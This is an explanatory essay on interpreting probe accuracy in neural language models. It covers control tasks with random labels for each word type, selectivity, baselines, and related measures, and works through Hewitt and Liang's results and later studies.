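# Control Tasks, Selectivity and Baselines for Interpreting Probe Accuracy

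## What a probe is and why its accuracy is ambiguous

A probe is a small supervised model that predicts a property of a text, such as a word's part of speech or the truth of a statement, from the internal vectors of a neural network. The network usually wasn't trained on labels for that property, so a probe that predicts it well looks like evidence that the network learned the property on its own. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, used the word "probe" for the linear classifiers they fitted to each layer of image-recognition networks. They compared these classifiers to thermometers, which can measure temperature at many places without affecting what they measure.

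In studies of language, the network being probed is called the encoder. It splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words), gives each token a starting vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a new vector for every token from its current vector and those of the surrounding tokens. A token's vector at a given layer is its representation there, typically a list of several hundred to a few thousand numbers. A word type is a distinct word in the vocabulary, and a word token is one occurrence of it, so "the dog chased the cat" has five word tokens and four word types. The encoder gives the two occurrences of "the" different vectors, but the word can usually still be identified from either one, and this causes much of the difficulty with probes.

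To probe a layer, a researcher freezes the encoder, so that its weights no longer change, and runs labelled sentences through it. The resulting vectors and their labels become the probe's training data, and the figure that papers report is the probe's accuracy on held-out sentences. The simplest design is the linear probe:

$$\hat{y} = \mathrm{softmax}(Ah + b)$$

Here $h$ is the representation, $A$ and $b$ are learned weights, and the softmax turns the scores into probabilities over the labels. A multi-layer probe adds one or more hidden layers, as in $\mathrm{softmax}(W_2\,g(W_1 h))$, where $g$ sets negative numbers to zero. With 1,024 numbers per vector and 45 labels, a linear probe has about 46,000 weights, while a probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units has more than a million.

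The classic experiments often use two encoders, ELMo and BERT. Peters, Neumann and colleagues (2018) presented ELMo in *Deep contextualized word representations*. It reads a sentence with recurrent networks, some running left to right and some right to left, and learns by predicting the next word in each direction. It supplies three vectors per token, one computed from the word's letters alone and one from each of two contextual layers. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) presented BERT in *BERT*. It is a transformer, in which every position can draw directly on every other. They built it with 12 or 24 layers and trained it mainly to fill in missing words from the text on both sides. Though both models are now old and small, Li and Subramani (2025) observe in *Model Internal Sleuthing* that knowledge of how language models encode linguistic information still rests mostly on early models like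 BERT. Their own study probed 25 models, up to Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters.

The classic tasks are grammatical. In part-of-speech tagging, the probe predicts the grammatical class of each word token. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) uses 45 classes. The class sometimes depends on context, as with "walk", which is a verb in "they walk" and a noun in "a long walk", but for many words the word type alone determines it. In dependency edge prediction, the probe receives the vectors for the whole sentence and, for one word at a time, picks the position of its parent, the word it depends on in the grammatical tree. In "the dog barked", "the" depends on "dog" and "dog" depends on "barked".

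### From a score to a claim

The inference that people draw from a good probe runs as follows.

1. The probe predicts the property with high accuracy on held-out data.
2. So the representation encodes the property.
3. So the network learned the property during its training.

A probe's accuracy can't be interpreted without a comparison. In *Probing Classifiers*, a critical review of the method, Belinkov (2022) imagines a probe that scores 87.8 and asks whether that is high or low.

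Whether 2 follows from 1 depends on what "encodes" means. If it means only that a function of this kind can recover the property from the vectors, the step is safe because 2 adds little to 1. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, uses this weaker reading, in which a high score means that the property is decodable. People who use probes usually want to show that the representation itself draws the distinction. A high score doesn't establish this, because the probe has its own training data and weights. The step from 2 to 3 fails whenever the information was already in the input and the network only passed it on.

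Some writers go further and conclude that the network uses the property. Belinkov cites work by Elazar and colleagues, who removed properties from a language model's representations and found that removing a property with a high probe score did not necessarily reduce the model's performance by much. Baselines for probe accuracy cannot settle whether the network uses a property, because that requires intervening on the network.

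*Designing and Interpreting Probes*, a blog post that accompanies Hewitt and Liang's paper, replaces the loose hypothesis with a narrower one. Under this hypothesis, the representation has features that predict the property, and a specified family of functions can extract them after training in a specified way on a specified dataset. The features must also generalise to held-out examples and do better than a baseline representation. Most of these qualifications concern the probe, its data and the baseline, so little of the hypothesis is about the network alone.

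### Rival explanations

If 80% of the test examples carry the same label, a predictor that ignores its input and always gives that label scores 80%. A probe's accuracy is informative only if it exceeds this majority-class baseline. Some studies instead report balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on each class, which gives the same predictor 50% on a two-class task. Uneven frequencies can also hide errors on rare cases, because overall accuracy mostly reflects the common ones. Li and Subramani's linear probes for inflection, such as plural and past tense, scored at least 0.9 in English at nearly all layers, but comparatives, superlatives and rare verb forms remained the most error-prone categories.

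Word identity can also make a probe's accuracy ambiguous. *Beyond Decodability* (Shen, Bentum and colleagues, 2026) describes a probe that predicts grammatical category with 85% accuracy. Many words occur almost exclusively in one category, so the probe may be identifying the word and getting the category as a by-product. Testing on held-out sentences does not expose this, because most of their words also appear in the training sentences. The same problem occurs with properties unrelated to grammar. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) describes how probes for the truth of statements failed on negated statements, which suggests that they had learned something correlated with truth in their training data.

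A probe can also extract information from an untrained network. Alain and Bengio fitted probes to a small network for recognising handwritten digits before training it, and its random layers cut the probes' error from 8% to 2%. A random layer still transforms its input, and some of those transformations happen to help a classifier. Many studies therefore repeat the probe on an untrained encoder.

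Luck is another possible explanation for high probe accuracy, and it is easy to forget. A multi-layer probe can reach a different solution from each random initialisation, which is why *DirectProbe* (2021) reports averages over 10 differently initialised runs of each classifier. Linear probes trained in the usual way mostly avoid this problem because, as Alain and Bengio point out, their training has no local minima to get stuck in. Their accuracy still depends on the choice of training and test sentences, though. Probing 80 layers and reporting only the best one also makes a high score by luck more likely.

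High accuracy can also come from the probe itself. In a toy example from *Designing and Interpreting Probes*, linguists sort the words of an invented language into classes Q, R and S, but a network's representations contain only two symbols, M and N, which do not separate R from S. If the representations also reveal which word each token is, a probe can memorise from its labels which words are R and which are S. It then scores highly even though the network does not distinguish the two classes. Larger probes can memorise more, and *On the data requirements of probing* (2022) lists this among the standing concerns about them. Hewitt and Liang compare probes to craftspeople, whose results depend on their skill as well as their materials. They devised control tasks, which assign a random label to each word type, to gauge how much a probe can do by memorising.

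Word identity and the probe's own learning can both confound the same experiment, because the probe can learn a rule that predicts the label from the word.

### The lossless-encoding argument

The worry about the probe has an extreme form. Hewitt and Liang state it in a sentence: from a lossless encoding, a sufficiently expressive probe with enough training data can learn any task. An encoding is lossless if no two texts get the same representation, so that some function $r$ recovers the text $x$ from the representation $h$. The label $y$ is in turn some function $t$ of the text, since annotators assigned it by reading. Hence

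$$y = t(x) = t(r(h)),$$

which depends on $h$ alone. A probe family rich enough to contain this function can find it, given enough examples, and at no point does the argument mention what the network learned. *Designing and Interpreting Probes* offers a comparison with photography. One can train a classifier to recognise objects in a camera's pictures, and nobody concludes that the camera has learned to recognise objects.

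*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that in decoder-only transformers, the left-to-right design of the GPT and Llama models, different prompts almost surely produce different vectors at the last token. The researchers also compared about 5 billion pairs of prompts and found no collisions, and they recovered 100 prompts exactly from the hidden states of GPT-2 Small. The proof holds at random initialisation as well as after training, so showing that the hidden states contain the information does not distinguish a trained network from an untrained one.

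The result treats the network's values as real numbers, whereas actual models store them at finite precision, a caveat that *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) repeats. It also does not extend to ELMo or BERT, where losslessness remains an assumption. Moreover, information can be present in hidden states without being easy to extract. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) says that hidden states determine the input, but that computing that input efficiently is difficult.

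Ease of reading is really what probing is about, and Alain and Bengio saw this at the outset. By a standard theorem, the data-processing inequality, no layer can hold more information about a property than the input does:

$$I(\text{property};\,\text{representation}) \le I(\text{property};\,\text{input}),$$

where $I$ measures how much one variable tells about another. If "encodes" meant "contains information about", the raw input would always do at least as well as any layer. Yet linear probes on ResNet-50, an image network, misclassified 99% of images from the raw input and 31% from the last of its 16 blocks. The information had not grown. A linear function could get at it more easily.

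The lossless-encoding argument therefore describes a limit that no actual probe reaches. A linear probe trained on the roughly 40,000 sentences that Hewitt and Liang used cannot learn every task. But there is no obvious point between that probe and an all-powerful one where a probe stops reading information from the representation and starts learning the task itself. This is why, according to the consensus that *Excess Separability* (2026) reports, accuracy is meaningful only relative to a declared control.

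### An invented example

Suppose a probe classifies sentences by whether they are about the future. On a test set of 1,000 sentences, 800 of which are not, the probe gets 900 right, an accuracy of 90%. Always answering "no" gets 800 right. A word-only predictor, a classifier that uses how often each word occurs but not the encoder's vectors, gets 880 right by learning that "will" and "tomorrow" are good signs. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) compares a similar predictor with probes for unsafe prompts.

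The probe beats the majority class by 10 points, but a classifier that sees only the words gets 8 of those points. The remaining 2 points amount to 20 test sentences. Each of the two scores has a standard error of about one point, so another sample of sentences could plausibly wipe out the gap. Some researchers fix a margin in advance. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) requires one of its probes to beat a word-count classifier by at least 10 points, which this probe would not do.

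The network may still encode something about the future. The probe may be reading a feature of the context that agrees with the cue words in most of these sentences, but we can't tell from this test set whether it is reading that feature or the words themselves. Sentences where the two disagree would tell us more, such as "the train leaves at six", which is about the future but doesn't contain "will", or "the lawyer read out the will", which contains "will" but is about the past.

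The same ambiguity arises in practice. In *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026), a probe on a 70-billion-parameter model identified the prompts that had led the model to give a divergent kind of response, with a balanced accuracy of up to 0.866. From layer 16 onward it beat all 200 runs with shuffled labels, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But the same kind of probe reached 0.72 on a 1-billion-parameter model that never produced such responses. The prompts that drew divergent responses from the larger model were more ambiguous than the others, and the small model represented that ambiguity too. Part of the remaining gap of about 14 points may only reflect the larger model's more detailed representation of the same prompts.

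Shuffled labels and the second model answered different doubts in that study, and the other explanations likewise need comparisons of their own.

| Explanation of a high score | Comparison that tests it |
|---|---|
| One label is very common | Majority-class baseline, or balanced accuracy |
| The words give the label away | Lexical baseline, or a probe on the encoder's input layer |
| Any network of that architecture passes the information on | The same probe on an untrained encoder |
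| The probe learned the task from its own training data | Control task with a random label for each word type |
| Luck in the run or the split | Repeated runs with new seeds and splits; labels shuffled across examples |

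## Control tasks with random labels for each word type

A control task keeps the sentences of a target task and replaces the labels with random ones. Hewitt and Liang make the replacement one word type at a time. For each type $v$ in the vocabulary they draw a rule $C(v)$, which they call a control behaviour, independently of the draws for all the other types. Every token of that type then gets its label from the rule, whatever sentence it appears in. For a sentence $x_1, \ldots, x_T$, the control task for part-of-speech tagging is

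$$f_{\text{control}}(x_1,\ldots,x_T) = (C(x_1),\ldots,C(x_T)).$$

The researcher trains a probe of the usual kind on the usual vectors, but with these labels, and measures its accuracy on held-out sentences.

Hewitt and Liang require a control task to have structure, meaning that a token's word type fully determines its label, and randomness, meaning that each type's label is drawn independently at random. The blog post *Designing and Interpreting Probes* explains why both are needed. No representation can have learned the random labels in advance, but the probe can learn them from its training data because they are fixed for each type. If every token had its own random label instead, the training labels would carry no information about the test labels, and even a probe that had memorized every training label would score at chance on held-out sentences.

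Short summaries of the method sometimes omit this point. *Understanding AI from the Inside* defines a control task as one that assigns random labels to inputs, with no mention of word types. A researcher who took that literally might shuffle labels across individual tokens. That is a different control, and its chance-level score would not measure how well the probe can memorise words.

Each control task belongs to one target task and has the same set of possible labels, so the same probe, with the same number of outputs and weights, can learn either task. Labels in a control task with two options would be much easier to guess than tags in a task with 45, so comparing the two accuracies would tell us little about the probe.

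### The two constructions

For part-of-speech tagging, $C(v)$ is one of the 45 tags. Hewitt and Liang draw each tag with the probability it has among the tokens of the real corpus, so a common tag in the real task tends to be common in the control task too. They add that the exact distribution isn't crucial. The match is only approximate, because a single draw fixes the label of every "the" in the corpus. The score from guessing can therefore differ between the two tasks. In *Probing via Prompting*, Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) gave each distinct word a random tag in the same way. Always guessing the most common label scored 12.58% on their real task and 6.58% on their control task.

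Dependency edge prediction needs a different construction, because its labels are positions in the sentence. A rule that always picked position 17 would make no sense in a sentence of six words. Hewitt and Liang therefore use three rules that work at any length, and draw one of them with equal probability for each word type:

- attach to self: the token's parent is the token itself, $y_i = i$;
- attach to first: the parent is the first token, $y_i = 1$;
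- attach to last: the parent is the last token, $y_i = T$.

These rules don't produce grammatical trees, in which no word can be its own parent. But Hewitt and Liang also score each word's parent separately in the real task and never require the probe's answers to form a tree, so both tasks have the same possible outputs.

The tagging construction carries over easily to other languages. Aduah and Meyer (2025), in *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages*, applied it to six languages, including Swahili, Igbo and isiXhosa. They drew a random tag for each distinct word in the dataset and used the same tags to relabel the training, validation and test sets. If they had drawn new tags for the test set, nothing the probe had memorised would have helped it there. They did not use the method for their other two tasks, named-entity recognition and news classification. In named-entity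 recognition, a name can span several words, and it isn't obvious how a rule for single words should label the whole name. In news classification, the label belongs to the whole text, so there are no word labels to replace.

### A sentence labelled by hand

The sentence "the cook can cook the fish" has six tokens and four word types. Suppose the random draws for tagging label "the" and "fish" as adverbs, "cook" as a preposition and "can" as a singular noun. Suppose the draws for dependency edges assign the rule *attach to first* to "the" and "fish", *attach to last* to "cook" and *attach to self* to "can".

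| Position | Word | Real tag | Control tag | Real parent | Control parent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | the | determiner | adverb | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | cook | singular noun | preposition | 4 | 6 |
| 3 | can | modal verb | singular noun | 4 | 3 |
| 4 | cook | base-form verb | preposition | none (root) | 6 |
| 5 | the | determiner | adverb | 6 | 1 |
| 6 | fish | singular noun | adverb | 4 | 1 |

In the real task, the first "cook" is a noun and the second is a verb, and only the context separates them. In the control task, both are tagged as prepositions in every sentence of the corpus. "The" and "fish" share a control tag by chance, as do many other pairs of words, because thousands of word types are randomly assigned only 45 tags. A probe can't infer anything about one of them from the other.

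### The accuracy ceiling

The probe cannot work out the control label of a word type that was absent from its training data. The draws are independent, so the context, the spelling and the labels of similar words are all useless. Let $s$ be the share of evaluation tokens whose type occurs in the training data, and let $g$ be the share of the remaining tokens that the probe gets right by guessing. A probe that has memorised every training type perfectly then has an accuracy of

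$$s + (1-s)\,g.$$

If 97% of the evaluation tokens belong to types seen in training, and the probe guesses 10% of the rest correctly, the ceiling is $0.97 + 0.03 \times 0.10$, or 97.3%. For dependency edges, any one of the three rules should be right for about a third of the unseen words, so the ceiling is 98% with the same share of seen tokens.

The share $s$ can be so high because it counts tokens. Even if half the word types in a test set are new, most of them may occur only once, while "the" and "of" appear in nearly every sentence. The real task has no such ceiling. A probe that wasn't trained on "briskly" may still tag it as an adverb because the word's vector resembles those of other adverbs. In the example, 97.3% is a perfect score on the control task but leaves room for improvement on the real task.

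At the other extreme, no word type occurs on both sides of the split, and the ceiling falls to $g$. Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) used this design in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* to test whether the hidden states of Llama, Qwen and Gemma models contain the number of times a given letter occurs in a word. They kept the words in the training, validation and test sets separate, argued that memorising words could then yield only chance accuracy, and left out the control task.

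They are right about whole words, since a control task on that split would have given chance accuracy for any probe. But a probe can also memorise smaller units. When a word consists of several tokens, their probe reads the vector of the last one, and two different words can end in the same token. For example, a probe that had learned the usual number of s's in words ending in "ness" could apply it to new words with that ending. A control task that gives each final token a random label could test how well the probe can memorise at this level.

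*Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (Wang, Mallinar and colleagues, 2026) covers both tasks where the training and test sets share the units that get random labels and tasks where they don't, using two Pythia language models at 19 points in their training. In the seven classification tasks, which include part-of-speech tagging, the training and test sentences share word types, so a control probe can score well by memorising. In the other five tasks, the probe predicts a number, such as a word's probability given the previous word. The control task for these assigns a random number to each single token, pair of tokens or run of three, depending on the task, and none of these units occurs in both the training and the test set. Wang and colleagues point out that memorising the training units can't help such a probe on the test set. A low control score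 on those five tasks therefore results from how the data is split, and isn't evidence that the probe is bad at memorising.

### What a successful probe has to do

To score well on the control task, a probe has to identify the word type from each vector and store a label for every type. A linear probe must do this with a single set of weights that maps every type's vectors to that type's label, even though words with similar vectors, such as "dog" and "cat", may have unrelated labels. A linear tagging probe has roughly 46,000 weights, which is little more than one per type for a vocabulary of 40,000 types.

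Hewitt and Liang write that only the probe itself can learn a control task, because the labels come entirely from the probe's training data. Li and colleagues conclude that control accuracy still depends on the representation as well as on the probe's expressive power. They reset all the weights of GPT-2 to random values and repeated the control task. Accuracy fell from 69.58% to 45.71% with a multi-layer probe and from 48.75% to 35.76% with a linear probe. The most likely reason is that the words were harder to recover from the randomised network.

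Higher control accuracy for one network or layer than for another may mean only that its vectors identify the words more clearly, not that the probe can store more.

The same dependence appears when researchers remove a property from a language model's representations. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) does this by training linear classifiers for the property and deleting the directions they rely on. When the classifiers are trained on a control task, the deletion removes the model's ability to tell arbitrary words apart, which the model needs to predict words at all. A classifier that has learned the random labels is therefore, in effect, detecting word identity.

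### The objection that control tasks remove ambiguity

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, agree that probing needs controls but object to this way of building them. In English, "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in a control task it always has the same tag. The structure requirement removes this ambiguity, and together with the randomness requirement it may leave a rather trivial task that doesn't resemble natural language.

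They support this by describing the best possible solver, which has no learned parameters. If a word occurred in the training data, it returns the label the word had there, and otherwise it returns the most common label. It errs only on unseen words that don't have the most common label, so its accuracy is

$$1 - (1-s)(1-g),$$

where $g$ is now the success rate of that guess. This is the same ceiling as before, rearranged, and the same numbers again give 97.3%. The ideal solver of a control task is a pure memoriser.

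I don't think this counts against the control task as a measuring device.

Hewitt and Liang set out to measure memorisation, and they state that a probe must memorise $C(v)$ separately for each word type. A task that a probe could also solve another way would measure memorisation less well. Suppose "love" had one random label as a subject and another as an object. To score well, a probe would have to read the word's grammatical role from the vector, so a low score could mean either that the probe had memorised badly or that the representation did not encode the role.

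The objection is stronger against reading control accuracy as an estimate of how much memorising contributed to the real score. In "the cook can cook the fish", a table with one tag per word gets all six control tags right but at most five of the six real ones, because it must get one "cook" wrong. Ambiguity limits what memorising can achieve in the real task but not in the control task. On the other hand, real tags are easier to store than random ones, since similar words tend to share them. Control accuracy is therefore neither an upper nor a lower bound on what the probe gained by memorising in the real task.

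The missing ambiguity probably matters little for tagging, because Pimentel and colleagues themselves conclude from experiments in eleven languages that words are not very ambiguous in their part of speech. It matters more for dependency edges. The real parents of "the" in the example are words 2 and 6, and in another sentence they would be at other positions. A probe could usefully memorise at most a tendency, such as that "the" depends on a word shortly after it, and none of the three control rules resembles that.

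A control task can also keep some ambiguity if it labels larger units, such as the pairs of tokens that Wang and colleagues use. "Love" could then have one label after "I" and another after "of", and the probe could still succeed only by memorising. The maximum accuracy would be lower, because more of the pairs in a test set are new, and the probe would also have to recover the previous word from the vector.

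Pimentel and colleagues also ask why memorisation should be penalised, given that people who learn a language memorise many words. But the language learner in this comparison corresponds to the network, whereas in a control task the probe memorises labels that the researcher supplied after the network had finished learning. Pimentel and colleagues reject this separation between network and probe on information-theoretic grounds. Even if one accepts it, a control task penalises memorisation only when a researcher subtracts the control accuracy from the real-task accuracy and prefers the probe with the larger difference.

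## Selectivity and what it shows about probe design

Hewitt and Liang call the gap between the two accuracies selectivity:

$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the target task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

If a probe tags 97.2% of held-out words correctly and a second probe of the same design, trained on the same vectors, predicts 71.2% of the random labels correctly, the selectivity is 26.0 points. Selectivity depends on both the probe design and the representation, including which layer the vectors come from.

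### Linear probes and probes with hidden layers

Hewitt and Liang measured selectivity on the first contextual layer of ELMo. They used sentences from the Penn Treebank, a corpus of English newspaper text annotated by hand for grammar. They reported accuracy on its development set. For tagging, they compared a linear probe with probes that have one or two hidden layers of 1,000 units.

A dependency probe has to score every word in the sentence as a possible parent, so it needs two vectors at a time. The simplest version is a bilinear probe, which scores word $j$ as the parent of word $i$ by

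$$h_j^\top A\, h_i + b,$$

where $A$ is a learned matrix. The multi-layer versions pass the two vectors through hidden layers together. With no restraints on the probes, the results were as follows (rounding puts one difference off by 0.1).

| Task | Probe | Target accuracy | Control accuracy | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tagging | Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Tagging | One hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
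| Tagging | Two hidden layers | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 |
| Dependency edges | Bilinear | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| Dependency edges | One hidden layer | 92.3 | 93.0 | -0.7 |
| Dependency edges | Two hidden layers | 93.9 | 92.0 | 1.9 |

Adding a hidden layer to the tagging probe raised accuracy by 0.1 points on the real tags and 21.6 points on the random ones. A probe that can memorise so much more could easily have picked up the extra 0.1 points by itself, so the gain isn't evidence about ELMo. Datta and colleagues cite the high selectivity of linear probes as one reason to trust their own, but the linear probe here also memorised, learning 71% of an arbitrary labelling.

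The pattern also holds in most of the newer models that Li and Subramani studied. They predicted inflection with a linear probe and with a probe that had 64 hidden units. Halfway up Llama 3.1 8B, the linear probe had an accuracy of 0.974 and a selectivity of 0.482, and the probe with hidden units had 0.977 and 0.414. Halfway up BERT Base, the two probes again had almost equal accuracy, but selectivity was 0.556 for the linear probe and 0.416 for the other.

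A negative selectivity means that the probe learned the random labels better than the real ones, not that the vectors lack the property. In the dependency control task, the probe only has to recognise a word and apply that word's rule, but the real task requires it to relate the word to the rest of the sentence. A probe can be good at both and slightly better at the control task. Hewitt and Liang also report a value of -1.0 for the same kind of probe with the same settings, so the exact size of such a small number means little.

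Selectivity can be negative for tagging too. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, repeated the tagging experiment on the test set using a probe with two hidden layers. On ELMo's lowest layer, it got 93.7% of the real tags right and 96.3% of the random ones. The vectors in that layer depend only on a word's letters, so the probe has to give "walk" the same tag whether it is a noun or a verb. This lowers its accuracy on the real task but not on the control task, which assigns each word a single tag.

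Wang and colleagues found negative selectivity on two of their tasks, dependency length and dependency depth, throughout the training of both Pythia models. They attribute this to how easily a linear probe can read word identity from the vectors. Selectivity on both tasks still rose steadily during training while control scores barely changed, so the probes were getting better at the real tasks.

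### Limiting what a probe can memorise

Hewitt and Liang then looked for ways to make each probe memorise less without losing accuracy on the real task. The most successful for tagging was a bottleneck. In a linear probe, they replaced the weight matrix with a product of two thin matrices, $A = LR$, which compresses each vector into a few numbers before the probe scores the labels. In a multi-layer probe, they shrank the hidden layer. With 10 hidden units instead of 1,000, the tagging probe with one hidden layer still reached 97.2% accuracy, while its control accuracy fell from 92.8% to 80.6%, raising its selectivity from 4.5 to 16.6.

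This is probably because real tags have a structure that survives compression. Thousands of nouns resemble one another, so a few directions can separate them from the verbs. Random labels follow no such pattern, so the probe has to distinguish thousands of individual words, which is hard to do with only ten numbers. The bottleneck also cuts the number of weights from more than a million to about 10,700. But the number of weights doesn't determine how much a probe can memorise. A linear probe with a bottleneck of 10 has the same number of weights, apart from bias terms, and reached only 64.0% on the control task.

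Training on 4,000 or 400 sentences instead of 39,832 also increased selectivity for tagging. Hewitt and Liang take this to suggest that real tags can be learned from fewer examples than random ones. This is plausible because a general rule also covers words the probe has never seen. But a smaller training set contains fewer word types, which lowers the control accuracy of even a perfect memoriser. For dependency edges, the smaller training sets significantly reduced accuracy on the real task.

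Weight decay, which penalises large weights during training, worked especially well for dependency edges. A probe may need large weights to give unrelated labels to words with similar vectors, which would explain why the penalty hurts memorisation more. The right amount of weight decay is hard to predict. Early stopping, which caps the number of training steps, made little difference to tagging but raised the selectivity of the multi-layer dependency probes.

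Dropout, the most popular restraint in probing studies at the time, did not consistently make multi-layer probes selective. It switches off a random share of a probe's inputs and hidden units at each training step. The next table compares probes without restraints, probes with 40% dropout, and probes whose settings Hewitt and Liang picked by hand for high selectivity. The hand-picked tagging probes all have a bottleneck of 10. Among the hand-picked dependency probes, the first two use weight decay and the third has 50 hidden units.

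| Probe (accuracy / selectivity) | No restraint | 40% dropout | Picked for selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tagging, linear | 97.2 / 26.0 | 97.1 / 29.8 | 97.0 / 33.0 |
| Tagging, one hidden layer | 97.3 / 4.5 | 97.5 / 4.1 | 97.2 / 16.6 |
| Tagging, two hidden layers | 97.3 / 4.2 | 97.4 / 3.4 | 97.2 / 15.4 |
| Dependency, bilinear | 89.0 / 6.6 | 90.4 / 16.7 | 91.0 / 7.9 |
| Dependency, one hidden layer | 92.3 / -0.7 | 93.8 / 0.7 | 90.5 / 6.2 |
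| Dependency, two hidden layers | 93.9 / 1.9 | 94.7 / 1.3 | 92.8 / 3.0 |

Both multi-layer tagging probes got better at the control task with dropout. Dropout usually helps a network apply what it has learned to new examples, and this can help on a control task because a word's random label is the same in every sentence. *Designing and Interpreting Probes* notes that regularisation does not necessarily encourage selectivity just because it narrows the gap between training and test accuracy.

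Dropout made three of the six probes more selective, most of all the bilinear one, whose selectivity rose from 6.6 to 16.7. (Hewitt and Liang's text gives 16.7 as the value without dropout, but their results table contradicts this.) With dropout, the bilinear probe was more than twice as selective as the bilinear version they picked, and 0.6 points less accurate. By their own criterion, dropout looks like the better choice for this probe.

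### Different errors at similar accuracy

Probes with nearly equal accuracy can still make different mistakes. Hewitt and Liang trained ten linear tagging probes and ten with one hidden layer, and inspected which tags each kind confused. The hidden layer helped most in telling adjectives from nouns, for example with "rental" in "rental equipment", which the treebank labels as an adjective. But the probes with a hidden layer were worse at singular proper nouns, and often labelled names ending in -s as plural, such as "Dataproducts" or the second word of "Environmental Systems Co."

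Hewitt and Liang suggest a possible cause, which is that a probe with a hidden layer may detect signs of a plural and signs of a proper noun separately and combine them into "plural proper noun", even where the combination is wrong. The distinction would then come from the probe rather than from ELMo. But a linear probe can also combine two signs, by adding their scores, so it isn't clear that the hidden layer is the cause.

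The error also differs from the memorisation that a control task measures. A probe that classifies an unfamiliar name as plural because it ends in -s is applying a spelling rule, which doesn't require a stored label for that name.

### Why selectivity values are hard to compare

Accuracies bunch together near their ceiling. The two multi-layer tagging probes both scored about 93% on the control task, so their selectivities of 4.5 and 4.2 are little help in deciding which can memorise more. Voita and Titov propose a measure without this limit. They calculate how many bits it would take to send the labels to someone who already has the vectors, including the cost of describing the probe:

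$$L = L(\text{probe}) + L(\text{labels} \mid \text{vectors}, \text{probe})$$

An arbitrary labelling needs a complicated probe, which makes the description length $L$ large even if the probe is accurate. On ELMo's first contextual layer, Voita and Titov's probe scored 97.5% on the real tags and 91.9% on the random ones, a difference of only 5.6 points, but the description lengths were 85 kilobits for the real tags and 470 for the random ones. They also report that description length stayed stable across ten probe settings, while accuracy did not, and conclude that researchers who use description length don't need to tune their probes for selectivity.

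How probes rank on selectivity also depends on whether it is calculated from accuracy or from cross-entropy, a loss based on the probability the probe gave to the right label. *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) compares the two versions. Their rankings of the probes were almost unrelated, with a rank correlation of 0.13 for English and 0.06 for French and Spanish.

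Selectivity also depends on how many test words occur in the training data. New words lower control accuracy, so they raise selectivity if accuracy on the real task stays the same. If the training and test sets share no words, as in Datta and colleagues' study of letter counts, selectivity is accuracy minus chance. Aduah and Meyer used selectivity to compare seven models on six African languages, and consider it a more reliable measure of what a model encodes than accuracy. Models tested on the same language at least share a vocabulary, but differences in vocabulary affect comparisons between languages. isiXhosa builds long words out of many parts, so its word forms repeat less often than those of Naija Pidgin, which could raise selectivity for isiXhosa regardless of what the models encode.

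On Wang and colleagues' number-prediction tasks, selectivity exceeds the real probe's own score. They measure performance on these tasks with $R^2$, the share of the variation in the target that the predictions explain, which is negative when the predictions are worse than always guessing the average. The control probes can't predict the values of units missing from their training data, so their $R^2$ can be negative. If the real probe scored 0.6 and the control probe -0.2, for example, the selectivity would be 0.8.

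Low selectivity can be just as misleading if the property is close to word identity. Li and Subramani also trained probes to predict a word's lexeme, the base form that "walk" and "walked" share. On Chinese text, a linear probe a quarter of the way through the layers of Qwen2.5-7B had an accuracy of 0.983 and a selectivity of 0.000. They take near-zero selectivity as a sign that surface correlations account for most of the high accuracy in early layers. However, Chinese words have few inflected forms, and for a word with a single form, learning its lexeme is almost the same task as learning a random label for it. Selectivity would therefore be about zero even if the vectors represented lexemes perfectly.

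There is also no agreed value at which a probe counts as selective enough. In *Probing LLMs for Joint Encoding of Linguistic Categories*, Starace, Papakostas and colleagues (2023) trained a tagging probe that reached 96% accuracy on the real task and 63% on the control task, and they accepted the 33-point difference as in line with earlier probes. But they used 17 tags instead of 45, and they trained on the random labels for only as many steps as the real task had taken. If random labels take longer to learn, the step limit will have increased the selectivity.

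Other studies set their own thresholds. *Cosine Misleads* (2026), which probes models that process images and text, treats selectivity above 25% as showing that a result isn't an artefact of the probe, and values under 10% as consistent with the probed position containing no information about the answer. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) uses a threshold of 0.20 for its headline effects. A 10% cut-off would rule out the unconstrained bilinear dependency probe on ELMo, which finds the right parent for 89% of words.

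### Error reduction for regression probes

A probe that predicts a number, such as a city's latitude, has no accuracy in the usual sense. Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard (2021), in *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?*, therefore compare errors, and use a ratio instead of a difference:

$$\text{error reduction} = 1 - \frac{\text{error on the target task}}{\text{error on the control task}}$$

The ratio is 1 for a perfect probe, 0 for one that does no better than the control, and negative for one that does worse. The control error is the average over ten shuffles of the target values among the places, with the probe retrained after each shuffle.

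They applied this to vectors for the names of 3,527 cities and 249 countries and territories. For city coordinates, a probe with one hidden layer reduced the error by 0.479 on the smaller BERT and 0.585 on the larger one. It reduced the error most, by 0.666, on Word2Vec, an older method that gives each word a single fixed vector. A ratio well above zero does not guarantee good predictions, since the probes for coordinates were still off by about 2,500 to 5,000 kilometres on average.

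The ratio has no units, so it can be used to compare errors in kilometres with errors in population. It also accounts for how few errors are left to remove. In Hewitt and Liang's study, the tagging probe with 10 hidden units and the bilinear dependency probe with dropout have almost the same selectivity, 16.6 and 16.7. The tagging probe has an error rate of 2.8% on the real task and 19.4% on the control task, an error reduction of 0.86. The dependency probe's error rates are 9.6% and 26.3%, an error reduction of 0.63.

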